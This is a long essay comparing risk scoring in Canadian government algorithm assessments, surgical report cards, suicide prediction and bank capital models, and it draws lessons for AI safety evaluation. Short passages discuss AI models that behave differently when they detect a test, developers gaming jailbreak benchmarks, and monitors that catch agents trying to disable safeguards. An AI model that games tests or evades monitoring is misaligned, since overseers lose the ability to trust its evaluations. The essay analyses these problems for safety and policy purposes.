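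The scale has also changed. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points, so a score of 40 was 32% of the maximum, compared with 24% now. Users had trouble with the percentages because the tool reported its results in points, according to a request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### How departments answer

Departments assess themselves and publish the results. Kaye interviewed the officials in charge, who acknowledged that the quality of the assessments varied. Computing staff had often completed the early ones without help from anyone who knew about law or human rights, and departments didn't have to consult the Treasury Board team. The officials thought quality had since improved, partly because departments had begun to involve more kinds of specialist.

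Some published assessments are close to a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps recalculate benefits records 30 points and Level I, with no peer review required. If the department used the 126-point version, two more points would have made a review compulsory. One such score isn't evidence of gaming. Researchers could look for scores bunched just below the boundaries, as investigators did with ambulance times, but Kaye counted only 22 published assessments in 2024, too few for a convincing test.

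Researchers have instead examined what the answers leave out. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) looked at the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system can approve eligibility in some cases, but only human officers can refuse a visa. The immigration department put it at Level II overall and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no". Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so the assessment contains little explanation of how the sorting affects applicants.

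Das and colleagues compared this assessment with posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. One person risked losing a job offer if the decision came late. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents there for the birth, but the department had already refused them visas once. For such people, a delay of a few months can do much of the harm that a refusal would. Neither the posts nor the assessment lets outsiders determine whether the sorting system caused any delay, and it may have shortened some waits. Reddit users are also not a representative sample of applicants.

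In December 2023 the immigration department told Parliament that it had received a "perfect score" for complying with the directive, the government's rules for automated systems, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The score is useful protection against criticism, but an applicant couldn't learn from it why a visa was taking so long.

The assessments have still given outsiders new information. Kaye spoke to Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticized the process but relies on its documents. One department published an unusually detailed attachment about a work permit system, and lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affected how the system categorized applicants. They could use those details to question how the system treated their clients, which the number at the top of the form would not have helped them do.

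### From hospitals to AI companies

AI developers run many of the tests by which others judge them, so they have the same opportunities to game the results as the ambulance trusts had. A company could train a model to refuse the particular prompts in a jailbreak test while similar prompts still worked. The model's failure rate would fall, but it would be only slightly safer. A model may also change its behavior when it detects a test, which is a problem hospitals didn't have.

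Bevan and Hood propose independent audits of the data, some unpredictability about when and how inspectors measure performance, and visits in person. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia seldom left a visit without a useful tip from a member of staff. These remedies suit AI companies fairly well. They would mean outside testers who keep some of their questions secret and can talk to a company's engineers without a manager in the room.

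AI companies may not be able to repeat England's success. The NHS counted something that happened to thousands of patients a day, and those patients could contradict the official figures. Researchers could also compare England with Scotland. Risk estimates for a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against victims' accounts, and researchers have no similar world without risk scores to compare with ours. The government could dismiss NHS managers for missing its targets, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own limits. Without that outside pressure, a company has less reason to cheat or to improve.

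Targets are more promising for the parts of AI safety that resemble hospital waiting times. A regulator could set a maximum time for fixing a reported security flaw or for telling the authorities about a serious incident. These events happen often enough to count, and the person who reported the flaw would know if the company had changed the date.

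## What happened when medicine scored risk?

Waiting-time targets measure what has already happened. Doctors and psychologists also use numbers to predict what will happen to a particular patient, and this use of numbers has the strongest evidence in its favour.

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making such predictions. A clinician can form a judgement from a patient's history, test results and behaviour in an interview, or somebody can enter the facts into a formula with fixed weights. Meehl reviewed twenty studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical methods consistently did better. Clinical psychologists responded to the book with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman, whom *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes.

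Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 later studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference to this pattern, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the patient. A later summary, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the studies, which seems to exaggerate the formulas' advantage a little.

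The formulas probably did better than clinicians partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts. Clinicians may also be poor at judging when they are right. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and a machine learning model was right 67% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no link between therapists' confidence and their accuracy, and no sign that therapists improved as they saw more patients.

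Meehl's comparison shows which method predicts better, but a doctor also needs to know whether the better one is good enough to act on. The studies also tested the formulas under conditions that were easy in one respect, because nobody involved stood to lose patients or a reputation over the result.

### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started a similar scheme in November of that year. Both states published risk-adjusted rates, meaning rates adjusted for how ill the patients were.

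Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in New York had fallen sharply. Another team compared New York's elderly patients with those in the rest of the country. Deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, a later study by Hannan, compared several regions and found lower death rates in those that published results or ran formal improvement programmes.

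These studies counted only people who had surgery. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 moderately ill patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 very ill ones, of whom 6% die. That is 7 deaths in 200 operations, or 3.5%. If the surgeons then turn away half of the very ill patients, the hospital has 4 deaths in 150 operations, or 2.7%. But if 10% of the 50 people turned away die without surgery, 9 people die in all instead of 7. Risk adjustment should remove the apparent improvement, but only if the state's records show how ill those 50 people were, and a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the records contain.

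Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore studied elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

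| Average hospital spending in the year before | New York and Pennsylvania, 1990 to 1994 | All other states, 1990 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | $3,110 to $3,373 (up 8%) | $2,660 to $2,910 (up 9%) |
| Bypass patients | $4,850 to $4,511 (down 7%) | $3,657 to $3,660 (no change) |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who got bypass surgery were healthier than before. This fits a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

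The report cards made very ill heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse overall. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because one version of the analysis found a significant rise among these sicker patients and another did not.

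When the economists looked only at people who had surgery, they found a fall in deaths much like the one in the earlier studies. The two sides disagree about whether surgery became safer or the patients became healthier, and about whether people who did not have surgery should be counted. The Medicare study that California Healthline described found some evidence against selection. Fewer New Yorkers left the state for a bypass, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have one. But Dranove and colleagues found the same increase in operations, all of it among the healthier patients.

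Dranove and colleagues' design is better for judging whether patients benefited, because it includes those the surgeons turned away. But only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had come in with a heart attack, so it leaves out most of them. The data also cover at most the first four years, too soon for bad surgeons to retire or good ones to expand. The harm is larger than the missing operations can explain. Among sicker patients, bypass surgery hardly changed and angioplasty, the main alternative, fell by less than two percentage points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not account for the whole increase in readmissions. They suggest that delays and other changes in care, which their data did not record, explain the rest.

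### Few deaths, many false alarms

Death after surgery is common enough to anticipate, so surgeons could avoid patients they expected to die. Suicide is much rarer, even among psychiatric patients, which limits how useful a risk score can be even when nobody tries to manipulate it.

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 8 of the 10 and about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags will die by suicide that year.

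The test is still very informative. Only 2 of the roughly 9,490 people it clears will die, so a patient it flags is about 75 times as likely to die as one it clears. It also classifies about 95% of all patients correctly, although a test that never flagged anyone would classify about 99.9% correctly.

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the event is in the group, and the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true cases the test catches divided by the share of other people it wrongly flags. Here the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds for someone the test flags. Odds of 10 to 9,990 become 160 to 9,990, a probability of 1.6%.

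Researchers often test a new score on a sample in which half the people have attempted suicide and half have not. The odds that someone in this sample is a true case start at 1 to 1. The same test raises them to 16 to 1 for the people it flags, so 94% of those people are true cases. If a hospital bought the test because of that figure, about 1.6% of the patients it flagged there would be true cases.

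*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculated what a positive result would mean in different groups. The algorithms it reviewed had likelihood ratios of roughly 6 to 10, so the last column describes a far better test than a typical algorithm.

| Event within a year | Base rate | Chance after a positive result, ratio of 10 | Chance after a positive result, ratio of 50 |
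|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

Real scores have performed about as badly as this arithmetic suggests. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that sorted patients into higher and lower risk. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44% had been rated lower risk, and newer studies did no better than older ones. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 statistical models that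 covered more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but typically no more than 1% of the people they flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records and concluded that machine learning algorithms were no better than the older scales. In studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms classed as low risk more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died.

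Doctors usually need a prediction for a much shorter period than a year, because they are deciding whether a patient can go home tonight. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) applied the accuracy that Large and colleagues had found to patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. For each correct warning, there would be about 77 false alarms when predicting deaths within a year, 660 within a week and at least 4,600 within a day. These modelled figures assume that a score predicts deaths within a day as accurately as deaths within a year. But so few patients die in a day that even a much better score would mostly raise false alarms.

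Abandoning the scores doesn't produce better forecasts. Teismann and colleagues describe a review of clinicians' own predictions, in which about 80% of the patients they considered at high risk did not go on to injure themselves, and 70% of those who did had been considered safe. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarizes an English study in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. These findings don't contradict Meehl, because many suicide scales are checklists whose weights nobody derived from data, and even a formula that predicts better than clinicians can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

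### What England used instead

In September 2022 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, told staff to stop using risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that staff should not use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who goes home either. NICE also told staff not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

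Rating a patient's suicide risk as either "low" or "high" can do harm. Teismann and colleagues write that little often happens after a "low" rating, while a "high" rating can restrict a patient's freedom or delay treatment for trauma. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction* cites guidance from the health service in England that 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide had been rated low risk at their last contact. Because most patients are rated low risk, a large share of deaths would come from that group even if the ratings had some value.

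Supporters of the guideline have also misread the numbers. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asked colleges to teach the new rules because the tools have a predictive value below 5%, "which means they are wrong over 95% of the time". That error rate applies only to the people the tools flag. The hypothetical test above has a predictive value of 1.6% but misclassifies only 5% of all patients.

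Some researchers think NICE went too far. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) points out that NICE's review of the evidence on such models included only two studies, and identifies 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of these on new groups of patients, and nearly all the studies had serious weaknesses, but five models did well on new data. An earlier article, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024), argues that a model should give a probability instead of a "high" or "low" label, and that a low predictive value doesn't by itself make a model useless. How high the probability needs to be to justify acting depends on what the doctor will do.

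*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model whose top 5% of scores at mental health clinics accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Only 0.26% of the patients with those scores, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days. Detaining 385 people to protect one would be indefensible, but phoning all 385 might be well worth doing. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective if a test identified at least 17% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other people. The algorithms in their review identify about 45% of cases with the same false alarm rate.

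They still oppose using the algorithms to allocate care, because more than half of the people who will harm themselves would score too low to get any. So the disagreement is largely about resources. A clinic that can help everyone doesn't need to rank its patients. If it has places for only one in twenty, choosing at random would reach about 5% of those who will die, and the model would reach nearly half. It would be fairer to compare the model with the clinicians who would otherwise choose, but reviews of their predictions give little reason to expect them to do much better.

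NICE instead recommends that a mental health professional talk with every patient who has self-harmed about why it happened and what would help, and then arrange care. Several of the treatments that can follow have good evidence behind them and don't require a risk score, including cognitive behavioural therapy, safety planning and brief follow-up contact, which Spittal and colleagues list among those that reduce repeated self-harm.

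There is less evidence about the conversation itself. Teismann and colleagues report an early study in which suicidal thoughts declined more after patients told their story in their own words than after a standard risk assessment. In CAMS, a structured approach they also describe, the patient and clinician work out together what is driving the crisis. CAMS reduces suicidal thoughts, but researchers have not yet shown that it prevents attempts. Teismann and colleagues concede that an assessment based on needs gives no clear rule for when to intervene or with which patients, so clinicians again use their own judgement for some of the decisions they used to base on scores.

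It remains unclear whether England's policy change has saved lives. Trials of a therapy can't answer this question. Researchers would have to compare services that stopped scoring patients with similar ones that continued, and follow very large numbers of patients because the outcome is so rare.

### Rare failures in AI systems

The same arithmetic applies to software that watches AI agents for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and try to disable a safeguard in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 80% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks would raise about 1,000 alarms a day, of which 8 would be real. Shutting down an agent at every alarm would be very disruptive, and staff who found nothing in the first 200 alarms might stop looking carefully.

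But a company can check an alarm more easily than a psychiatrist can. The agent has already acted, so a reviewer can read the record and often find out whether the alarm was false. A large company can afford to have 1,000 records read a day, and nobody loses their freedom during the review. A low predictive value is therefore a much weaker objection to a monitor than to a suicide scale, provided that somebody reads the records.

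Testing a new model before its release raises a different problem. The base rate is unknown because there is no large group of similar models in which to count how many seriously misbehave. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If someone initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.1%, a positive result raises it to only 1.6%. If they start at 10%, the same result raises it to 64%, which would be a strong reason to delay the release.

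The 80% is also much harder to establish than it is in medicine. Psychiatrists eventually learn which patients a scale missed. AI testers can build dangerous models on purpose and measure how many the test catches, but a model that became dangerous by accident might be harder to catch. A pass lowers a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous to about 2% if the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but only to just under 9% if it catches 20%.

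## What happened when finance scored risk?

Banks can check a risk score much sooner than psychiatrists or AI testers can. Market prices move every day, so a bank knows each evening how much it has made or lost. It also has years of records on borrowers who failed to repay. Banking is therefore where risk scores are most likely to work well.

### The loss on a bad day

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a given period, with a given probability. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. It expects to lose more on the other day, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

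Suppose two portfolios each face 1,000 equally likely days, sorted from best to worst.

| | Best 990 days | Next 8 days | Worst 2 days | 99% VaR | Average loss on the 10 worst days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | Loses up to $10 million | Loses $11 million | Loses $15 million | $10 million | $11.8 million |
| Portfolio B | Loses up to $10 million | Loses $11 million | Loses $400 million | $10 million | $88.8 million |

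The last column gives the expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR cut-off. A trader could turn A into B by selling other investors insurance against a market crash. The premiums would bring in money on ordinary days, and VaR would not rise.

*Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and Mackenzie, 2007) traces part of VaR's method to computer programs used by options-trading firms in Chicago in the early 1980s. The programs revalued a portfolio under many possible price changes to estimate the most it might lose in a day.

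Regulators adopted the idea in 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced rules on how much capital banks need against falls in market prices. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks could use a standard formula or their own models, with VaR as the measure. The Committee later said it had chosen VaR largely because of precedent and industry practice, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*.

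One way to check a 99% VaR is to count the days when losses exceed it. There should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Portfolios A and B would do equally well on this test. Portfolio B has about a 61% chance of going a year without a $400 million loss, so its owners could easily mistake it for A.

### What the models missed in 2007

In August 2007, as the financial crisis began, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how much prices usually vary. The economist John Kay points out that a bank that checked its positions daily for a million years would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing such a move. Kay concludes that no 25-standard-deviation move had happened and that Goldman's models were wrong. Even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the models should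 have stopped trusting them after the first day.

The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the earlier rules assumed a bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten days without moving prices. But many banks held similar positions, and in the crisis they could not get out of them quickly. Ten days was also too short to capture the chance that a borrower would default.

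The models overstated how much diversification reduced banks' risk. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $10 million. If their results follow a bell curve and are unrelated, their combined VaR is about $14 million, because one desk often gains when the other loses. If they always rise and fall together, it is $20 million. Banks estimated these relationships from data collected before the crisis, and the benefit of diversification disappeared during it. Banks could also move assets between two sets of accounts to get the lower capital requirement. FSI's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) says banks' trading positions were "materially undercapitalised" before the crisis.

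In 2009 regulators added a second VaR, calculated for a period of market stress. This raised the capital requirement, but the second VaR also left out losses with less than a 1% chance of happening, so banks still had a reason to hold portfolios like B. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, and the Committee adopted the change in 2016. It planned to introduce the new rules in 2019, then postponed them to 2022.

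Expected shortfall removes much of the reward for hiding losses in the tail. The trader who turns A into B now raises the score from $11.8 million to $88.8 million. But the bank can calculate that score only if it knows about the two worst days. Four years of records would have about a 14% chance of containing neither, in which case the estimate would make B look much like A. An average of rare losses is also harder to check than a count of bad days. *In-depth introduction*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, reports that regulators wanted to keep VaR for testing models against results even as they replaced it for setting capital.

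The new rules also limit what banks can model. If a market factor has too few observed prices, the bank must leave it out of the expected shortfall model and meet a separate capital requirement for it, so the bank can't treat the risk as zero just because it lacks data.

### German banks and their borrowers

Loans are a better test of risk scores than market crashes, because companies default every year. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied loans that German banks reported to the central bank between 2008 and 2012. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year and hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers. Supervisors had to approve the models it used. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, only 45 chose this approach, and most of those were large.

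Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own risk estimates affected the capital required for some of its loans but not others. Behn and colleagues compared two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, where only one of the banks could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

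These estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. They averaged 1.8%, while 2.1% to 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For loans where the estimates didn't affect capital, the average estimate was 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted. The recession affected both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The next table divides the loans that came under the new rules into four equal groups.

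| Default probability reported by the bank | Actual default rate compared with reported | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured loans, as reported | Capital needed at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

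Random error would explain some of this pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many of the accidentally low estimates in the first group. But sorting should also put the accidentally high estimates in the last group, and the estimates there were still too low. With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

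The banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans whose risk estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold, and 7.9% on the others. The difference persisted for loans to the same company in the same year. Lenders usually charge more when they expect more defaults, so the banks seem to have known that the loans in the first group were riskier than they reported. The interest rates are less certain than the default rates because the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

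An honest bank could also end up with low estimates. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank makes the loan and its estimate enters the records. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. But banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same companies, which fits a deliberate effort to save capital. The bias was largest in new loans. When the rules changed, the banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors might have noticed. They may have lowered estimates for new loans by leaving out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers.

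The models that supervisors had approved were nevertheless better than the others at separating borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. Suppose three companies have true default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a bank reports 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. The bank has ranked the companies correctly, so a loan officer could use the ranking to choose between them. But the bank would hold too little capital, because the amount it needs depends on the probabilities themselves. Showing that a formula ranks people or companies well, as many of the medical studies did, doesn't show that its probabilities are right.

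Another German study suggests that the problem extends beyond capital rules to accounting. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) looked at rules under which a borrower's internal rating affects how much a bank must set aside for future losses. Banks that had to adopt the rules gave better ratings to the same borrowers.

### Fraud, mistakes and broken computers

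Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed procedures, people or systems, or from outside events. It ranges from a mistyped payment to a rogue trader. Basel II let banks model it too, with their supervisors' approval, but the 2017 reforms required them to use a standard formula instead.

Banks have thousands of records of small mistakes, but few have suffered a fraud as large as the one at Société Générale in 2008. There is about a 90% chance that a bank's last ten years of records include no once-in-a-century loss. Its modellers have to estimate large losses by extending a curve fitted to small ones, and several curves may fit the small losses equally well but produce very different estimates of the large ones. Mistyped payments and rogue trading also have different causes, so collecting more records of mistyped payments may do little to help a bank estimate its losses from rogue trading.

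Bankers disagreed about this long before the reforms. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, reports on 128 interviews at seven banks, which she identifies by invented names or letters. Fraser Bank gathered loss data and built models even for tax and computer failures. Bank C's chief risk officer compared this approach to judging road safety by counting deaths, which depend on both the road and the drivers. The officer called a capital charge "just kind of a fine" that gave staff no incentive to make fewer mistakes. Goethebank's operational risk director thought it "senseless" to spend effort on a figure that would be wrong when a disaster came. The director still kept a database of losses and used it to investigate what had gone wrong.

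### Letting models decide or asking them for advice

Mikes argues that such disagreements reflect two cultures of risk management. In banks with "quantitative enthusiasm", risk officers try to measure as much as possible, combine the results into one figure and use it to control the business. In banks with "quantitative scepticism", they treat models as indicators of trends and rely on experience to interpret the figures. Mikes places Fraser and three other banks in the first group, and Goethebank and two others in the second.

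The difference affected how people spent their time. In risk meetings at Goethebank's insurance business, people discussed quantitative analysis for 15 to 30 minutes and special topics that nobody could quantify for 45 to 90. At Bank E, risk officers had to approve each large loan. One rejected a loan to a sugar company with excellent accounts because its business depended on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended, and the company failed.

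Fraser based its managers' evaluations and pay on the figures, so managers fought over them. The bank's fastest-growing division rejected a new method that would have assigned it much more capital. After a two-year dispute, the head of the team behind the method left the bank. A committee that included the powerful divisions then agreed on a compromise that was much closer to what other banks did. Fraser's "objective" figure was partly negotiated, like the army engineers' benefit–cost ratios.

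The enthusiasts also separated measuring risk from deciding what to do about it. After Bank B suffered large losses in the financial crisis, its director of risk methods said that recommending action to the board was "not my job". Bank A's risk officer had likewise left major changes in the outside world for the chief executive and the board to consider. Their models covered normal conditions, and everyone could easily assume that someone else was thinking about abnormal ones.

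Scepticism also had drawbacks. In 2002, Goethebank's risk model showed that the insurance business's share portfolio was getting riskier, but managers acted only after the losses appeared in the accounts. Bank D's risk officer admitted that the bank's caution made it lag behind competitors in good times.

Mikes's evidence shows that banks with similar models can use them very differently. It is weaker evidence about which culture is safer, because most of it comes from risk officers describing their own work, and they are more likely to remember the sugar company than a good borrower turned away by mistake. *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time* concludes that an approach may suit some banks but not others. Choosing an approach may also become harder as models grow more complicated. *Model Talk*, a study of automated trading firms, finds that machine learning is displacing human judgement there.

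### How an inaccurate model can help

Millo and MacKenzie argue in *The usefulness of inaccurate models* that financial risk models succeeded mainly because they helped people communicate and organize their work, and less because they were accurate. Even a model that fails in a crisis may therefore be worth keeping.

One example is the Chicago options market. A clearinghouse stood between buyers and sellers and had to pay if either side failed to, so it collected deposits from traders to cover possible losses. In the late 1970s, it calculated deposits by dividing each portfolio, often of 100 to 200 options and shares, into standard combinations. Each portfolio could be divided in many ways, and every night the clearinghouse had to search for the division that required the smallest deposit. Traders kept inventing new combinations and complained when the clearinghouse skipped the difficult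 ones.

By 1986 the clearinghouse had a system that used an option-pricing model to estimate each portfolio's worst likely loss. Traders already used similar programs to plan their trades. The clearinghouse and traders still disagreed about particular portfolios, but their disputes were easier to settle now that they agreed on how to measure the risk. Millo and MacKenzie call such a model a boundary object, something different groups can share but use for different purposes.

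In October 1987 American share prices had their worst one-day fall since 1929, and the models failed. Some programs valued the right to buy a share at more than the share itself, which no buyer would pay. Price moves that the models predicted would happen once in several decades happened several times a day.

The market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was sceptical of such models before the crash but approved the clearinghouse's system afterwards, provisionally in 1994 and fully in 1997. Its tests, during a calm period, had shown that the system predicted daily gains and losses better than the old method. An official who led the review accepted that the system would not provide enough money in a crisis: "So the model is always wrong!" But the Commission's rule was meant to protect brokers' customers from ordinary losses, and nearly everyone in the market already used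 similar models.

This is a good defence of using the model to set daily deposits, but not of using it to prepare for a crash. VoxEU's *What are risk models good for?* similarly argues that statistical models can help individual firms with everyday risks but are of little or no use for extreme ones. A shared model can also make a crash worse if it leads many firms to hold the same positions and sell them at the same time. The clearinghouse later built a version that treated extreme price moves as far more likely, but in late 2002 the Commission's requirements still relied on the older model.

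### What AI developers can learn from banks

The German banks' errors came to light because thousands of loans defaulted and the central bank had a record of them. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a company estimates the annual chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 and the true figure is nine in 10,000, ten years without a disaster would be about equally likely either way. The company's tests might still rank its AI systems correctly by risk, as the banks' models ranked borrowers, even if all its estimates of harm were too low.

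No capital charge depends on an AI risk score, so a developer can't save money by gradually lowering its estimates as a bank can. It may still have a strong reason to keep a score just below a threshold that would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. When a bank underestimates its risks, its shareholders' capital still covers some of the losses, whatever caused them. An AI developer has no equivalent reserve, and money could not undo a loss of human control in any case.

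An assessor may be able to check a developer's risk estimates without waiting for a disaster. Behn and colleagues compared the risk estimates banks gave their supervisors with the interest rates they charged customers, where a mistake would cost the banks money. An assessor could similarly compare a developer's published estimate of the danger from its AI agents with how the company treats those agents. If the developer reports a very low risk but won't let the agents use its most valuable systems unsupervised, the assessor should ask why. The reason could be innocent, such as concern about ordinary programming mistakes. Insurance prices might be another useful comparison.

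AI regulators could also copy the separate capital requirement for risks that banks can't model, by requiring extra safeguards for any serious danger that a developer has no good way to measure. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite and gives unknown answers the lowest risk score. Requiring extra safeguards would give developers a reason to invent better tests, but also a reason to claim that a poor test was good enough.

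Shared tests could give AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators the same figures to argue about, as the options model did in Chicago. But the clearinghouse recalculated the deposits it required every day and could ask for more money the next morning. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download because a shared test underestimated the risk, it can't get all the copies back.

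## Who answers for a decision once there is a score?

A score can change who is accountable for a decision, meaning who has to explain it to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a court, an employer or voters. If a shared test underestimates the danger of an AI model and people die, the company that released the model can point to the test result, the testers can say they only ran the test, and the regulator can say the whole industry relied on it.

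The imaginary release committee saw a 2.4% failure rate on chemical weapons. If company policy had set a limit of 1%, the members would be easier to blame if they approved the release, because they couldn't claim afterwards that nobody had warned them. If the limit had been 5%, they could defend themselves by saying they followed the policy, whether or not it was sensible. If an outside firm had supplied the rating of "medium", the committee could shift responsibility to that firm. Or nobody might be answerable, because the testers only measured, the committee only applied the limit, and the person who chose the limit has since left the company.

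### Experts who manage their own risk

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, noticed the shielding effect among auditors. An auditor is supposed to reduce the risk that a company's accounts are badly wrong, which Power calls the primary risk. The auditor also faces a secondary risk, that clients or investors will sue or lose trust over accounts the auditor approved. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) argues that professions, companies and governments were putting more and more of their effort into managing secondary risk.

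After each scandal, organizations add controls and ask staff to document that they followed them. Each rule may be reasonable on its own, but together they distract people from the original danger, much as the theory of risk colonization describes. Power's example is student references, which university staff made blander over the years to protect themselves. Employers then hired consultants to find the information that the references no longer contained. No individual can easily reverse this, because a person who writes candidly when others don't takes all the risk.

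An AI tester could manage secondary risk by rating every model "high". Nobody could then accuse the tester of missing a danger, but the company would learn nothing about which model to hold back.

Power's evidence is mostly illustrative. The lecture began with a look through twenty years of accountancy magazines, which Power calls impressionistic, and it doesn't measure how much effort went into either kind of risk. Power also concedes that the two can coincide, since a firm that depends on its reputation has good reason to protect it. The accountancy firm Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Some responsibility moved to the people who had certified the numbers, but Enron's former chief executive also went to prison.

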